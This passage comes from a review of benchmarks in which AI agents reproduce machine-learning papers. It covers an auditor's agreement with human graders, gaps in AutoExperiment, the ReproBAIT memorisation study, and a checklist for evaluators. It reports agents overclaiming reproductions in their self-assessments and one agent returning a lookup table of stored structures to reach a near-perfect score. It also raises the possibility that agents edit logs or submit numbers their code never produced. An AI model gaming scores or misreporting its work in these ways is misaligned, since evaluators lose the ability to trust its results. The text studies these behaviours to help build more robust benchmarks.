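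Three people graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. If their grades are taken as correct, the auditor had an F1 score of 0.82 for identifying reproductions. The auditor confirmed 73 runs. If the people confirmed the same number, both would have confirmed about 60 of the same runs, and each would have confirmed about 13 that the other rejected. The auditor is accurate enough to compare groups of papers, but not to settle a dispute about a single run.

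At least one of the auditor's rejections looks unfair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash tested the trained object detector released for CQ-DINO and got exactly the published 46.3%. The auditor gave the run 4 out of 10 because the target described a full training run. But the agent hadn't seen the target's detailed settings, and its instructions were to test a released model, not retrain it, when that model produced the headline result.

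The agents' own reports were much less reliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the auditor confirmed 73. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had eight more runs confirmed than it claimed, so at most 65 of the 128 claims can have been right by the auditor's standard. Some of those eight may be due to missing reports rather than underclaiming, since 37 of the runs that started ended without a readable self-assessment.

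The auditor never reruns an experiment, so its verdict depends on the records. The agent can edit some of those records, including its command log, and the harness wouldn't detect the changes. The human graders worked from the same files, so their agreement with the auditor doesn't rule out tampering. Keeping a second copy of the logs where the agent can't reach it would solve the problem.

Tracing a number to a run also can't show whether the agent remembered the code. All four models are newer than the papers, and Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that a memorised bug fix would count as a success. Memorisation is less likely for papers whose authors never released code.

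### What AutoExperiment leaves open

Kim and colleagues score the numbers an agent submits without rerunning its code, so the agent could submit a number its code never produced.

The agent would have a hard time guessing a passing number because it doesn't see the published results, and a shortened experiment gives different results anyway. But the agent has a command line, so if the sandbox has internet access, it could download the paper's original code and run it.

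Removing the numbers does not stop an agent from remembering the code. The four papers date from 2022 and 2023 and have public repositories, while the models in the main experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. A function would pass whether the agent recalled it from training or worked it out from the paper.

There is some evidence that the models weren't reproducing whole repositories from memory. Without the paper, GPT-4o passed none of the samples with four missing functions, although a model that had memorized the repositories should have passed some. The published example run also contains a mistake that a copy of the original code probably wouldn't. The paper's formula for the RRR loss divides each attribution by the largest absolute value, but the agent divided by the largest value. Both give the same result if the attribution with the largest absolute value is positive. If the attributions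 are 2, −4, 1 and 0, and only the first pixel is inside the box, the correct loss is 1.06 and the agent's is 4.25.

The agent never fixed this. With one pass over ten images, the error may have been too small to push the results outside the 5% margin, so the run could have passed with a wrong function.

A benchmark builder could close most of these gaps:

- Copy the agent's new functions into a clean copy of the repository and score the results of a fresh run. As in PaperBench, the fresh run makes a typed-in result useless. The clean copy also undoes any changes the agent made to other files, such as the one that calculates accuracy.
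- Use different images or a different random seed in that run, for both the agent's code and the reference code. A function that returns a stored answer would then usually fail.
- Compare each new function with the original on a few small inputs. One input with a large negative attribution would have exposed the mistake in the RRR loss.
- Rename the files, functions and variables, and see whether success falls. The new names should be just as informative as the old ones, or the task becomes harder for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, the class for the RRR loss could become `BackgroundPenalty`.
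- Change the method in both the paper and the reference code, for instance by using the fourth power of each attribution where the authors used the square. An agent that follows the paper will write the new formula, and one that relies on memory will tend to write the old one. This is practical in AutoExperiment because the target comes from a fresh run and not from the published paper.
- Use papers that came out after the model's training data ends. This is the best protection against memorised code, but the builder has to find new papers for each generation of models.

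### ReproBAIT: rebuilding tools from an abstract

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of memorisation while testing how much a paper helps an agent. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asked four agents to rebuild selected functions of three machine-learning tools used in biology. Two are open source, one from 2022 and a more complex one from 2025. The third is closed source, but its developers have published a paper about it.

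The agents got either the paper's abstract or its full text, along with training data and 12 hours on one GPU. They could use the network only to install software packages. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with the abstract and three with the full text, for 72 attempts in total. The score is the new tool's performance on one chosen measure, as a percentage of the released tool's.

On the 2022 tool, agents averaged 84.5% with the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper, and all four did better with the paper. The authors' own training code reached 89% under the same limits. The closed-source tool was too easy to show a difference, since average scores were close to 100% either way. No agent clearly reproduced the 2025 tool.

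An agent that does well with only an abstract may be skilled, or it may remember the rest of the paper. The abstract-only instructions for the 2022 tool also named the tool and cited the paper, which could have prompted the agent to recall it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran two tests for memorisation.

In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the record of each attempt and looked for details of the original tool that weren't in the supplied material. It found clear evidence of recall in seven attempts and suggestive evidence in 17. Of those 24 attempts, 17 involved the 2022 tool, which has had the most time to spread online.

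This test can miss an agent that uses what it remembers without mentioning it. It can also give false alarms. Three of the flagged attempts were on the closed-source tool, and in all three the agent had the full paper. The agent might have remembered an online discussion of the tool, but it seems more likely that the judge mistook something from the paper, or a common coding choice, for a memory.

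The second test measures how much of the agent's code matches the original exactly for at least 25 tokens in a row, where a token is a unit of code such as a name or a bracket. The highest average was 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 when given only the abstract for the 2022 tool. No attempt at the 2025 tool had more than 0.3%. A match that long is unlikely to be chance unless the code is very standard. But a low figure is only weak evidence that the agent didn't rely on memory, because it could reproduce the whole design from memory with different variable names and have no matches. The test can't be used for the closed-source tool, which has no public code to compare with.

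Given only the abstract of the 2022 tool, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82% with no flagged attempts and no measurable overlap, so an agent can probably score that high without memorised code. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101%, but the judge flagged all three of its attempts, so memory may explain its lead.

### High scores from stored structures

The 2025 tool generates new structures. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% on this task, and no other agent averaged more than 23%. But in all six attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol had built a lookup table of known structures and returned those instead of training a model to generate new ones. In each attempt, between 86% and 98% of its outputs were nearly identical to entries in a public database.

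To prevent cheating, Muthupandiyan and colleagues kept the test data and scoring program in a separate environment, stopped any process the agent had left running, and checked that the submitted files didn't change during scoring. These precautions couldn't prevent the lookup table, because the main score measured whether each structure was usable and not whether it was new. The researchers exposed the problem by comparing the outputs with known structures.

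FrontierCS 2 also uses hidden tests, which work best when each test has its own right answer. When many answers are acceptable, the scorer also has to check where the submitted answer came from.

### A checklist for published scores

1. Find out what the agent started with: how much of the code, which parts of the paper, and whether it could see the target number.
2. Check what counts as success. Matching a result, beating it and earning part of a rubric's marks are different achievements.
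3. Find out where the scored number came from. A fresh run by the scorer is the best evidence, followed by logs that the agent couldn't edit. The agent's own report is the weakest.
4. Look for shortcuts, such as internet access, old result files or a measure that a lookup table could satisfy.
5. See whether anyone checked the method as well as the number, and how often that checker agreed with people.
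6. Compare the date of the paper and its code with the model's training data. If the code is older, look for a test with renamed code, an altered method or newer papers.
7. Check the number of papers, the number of attempts and the harness before comparing the score with another one.
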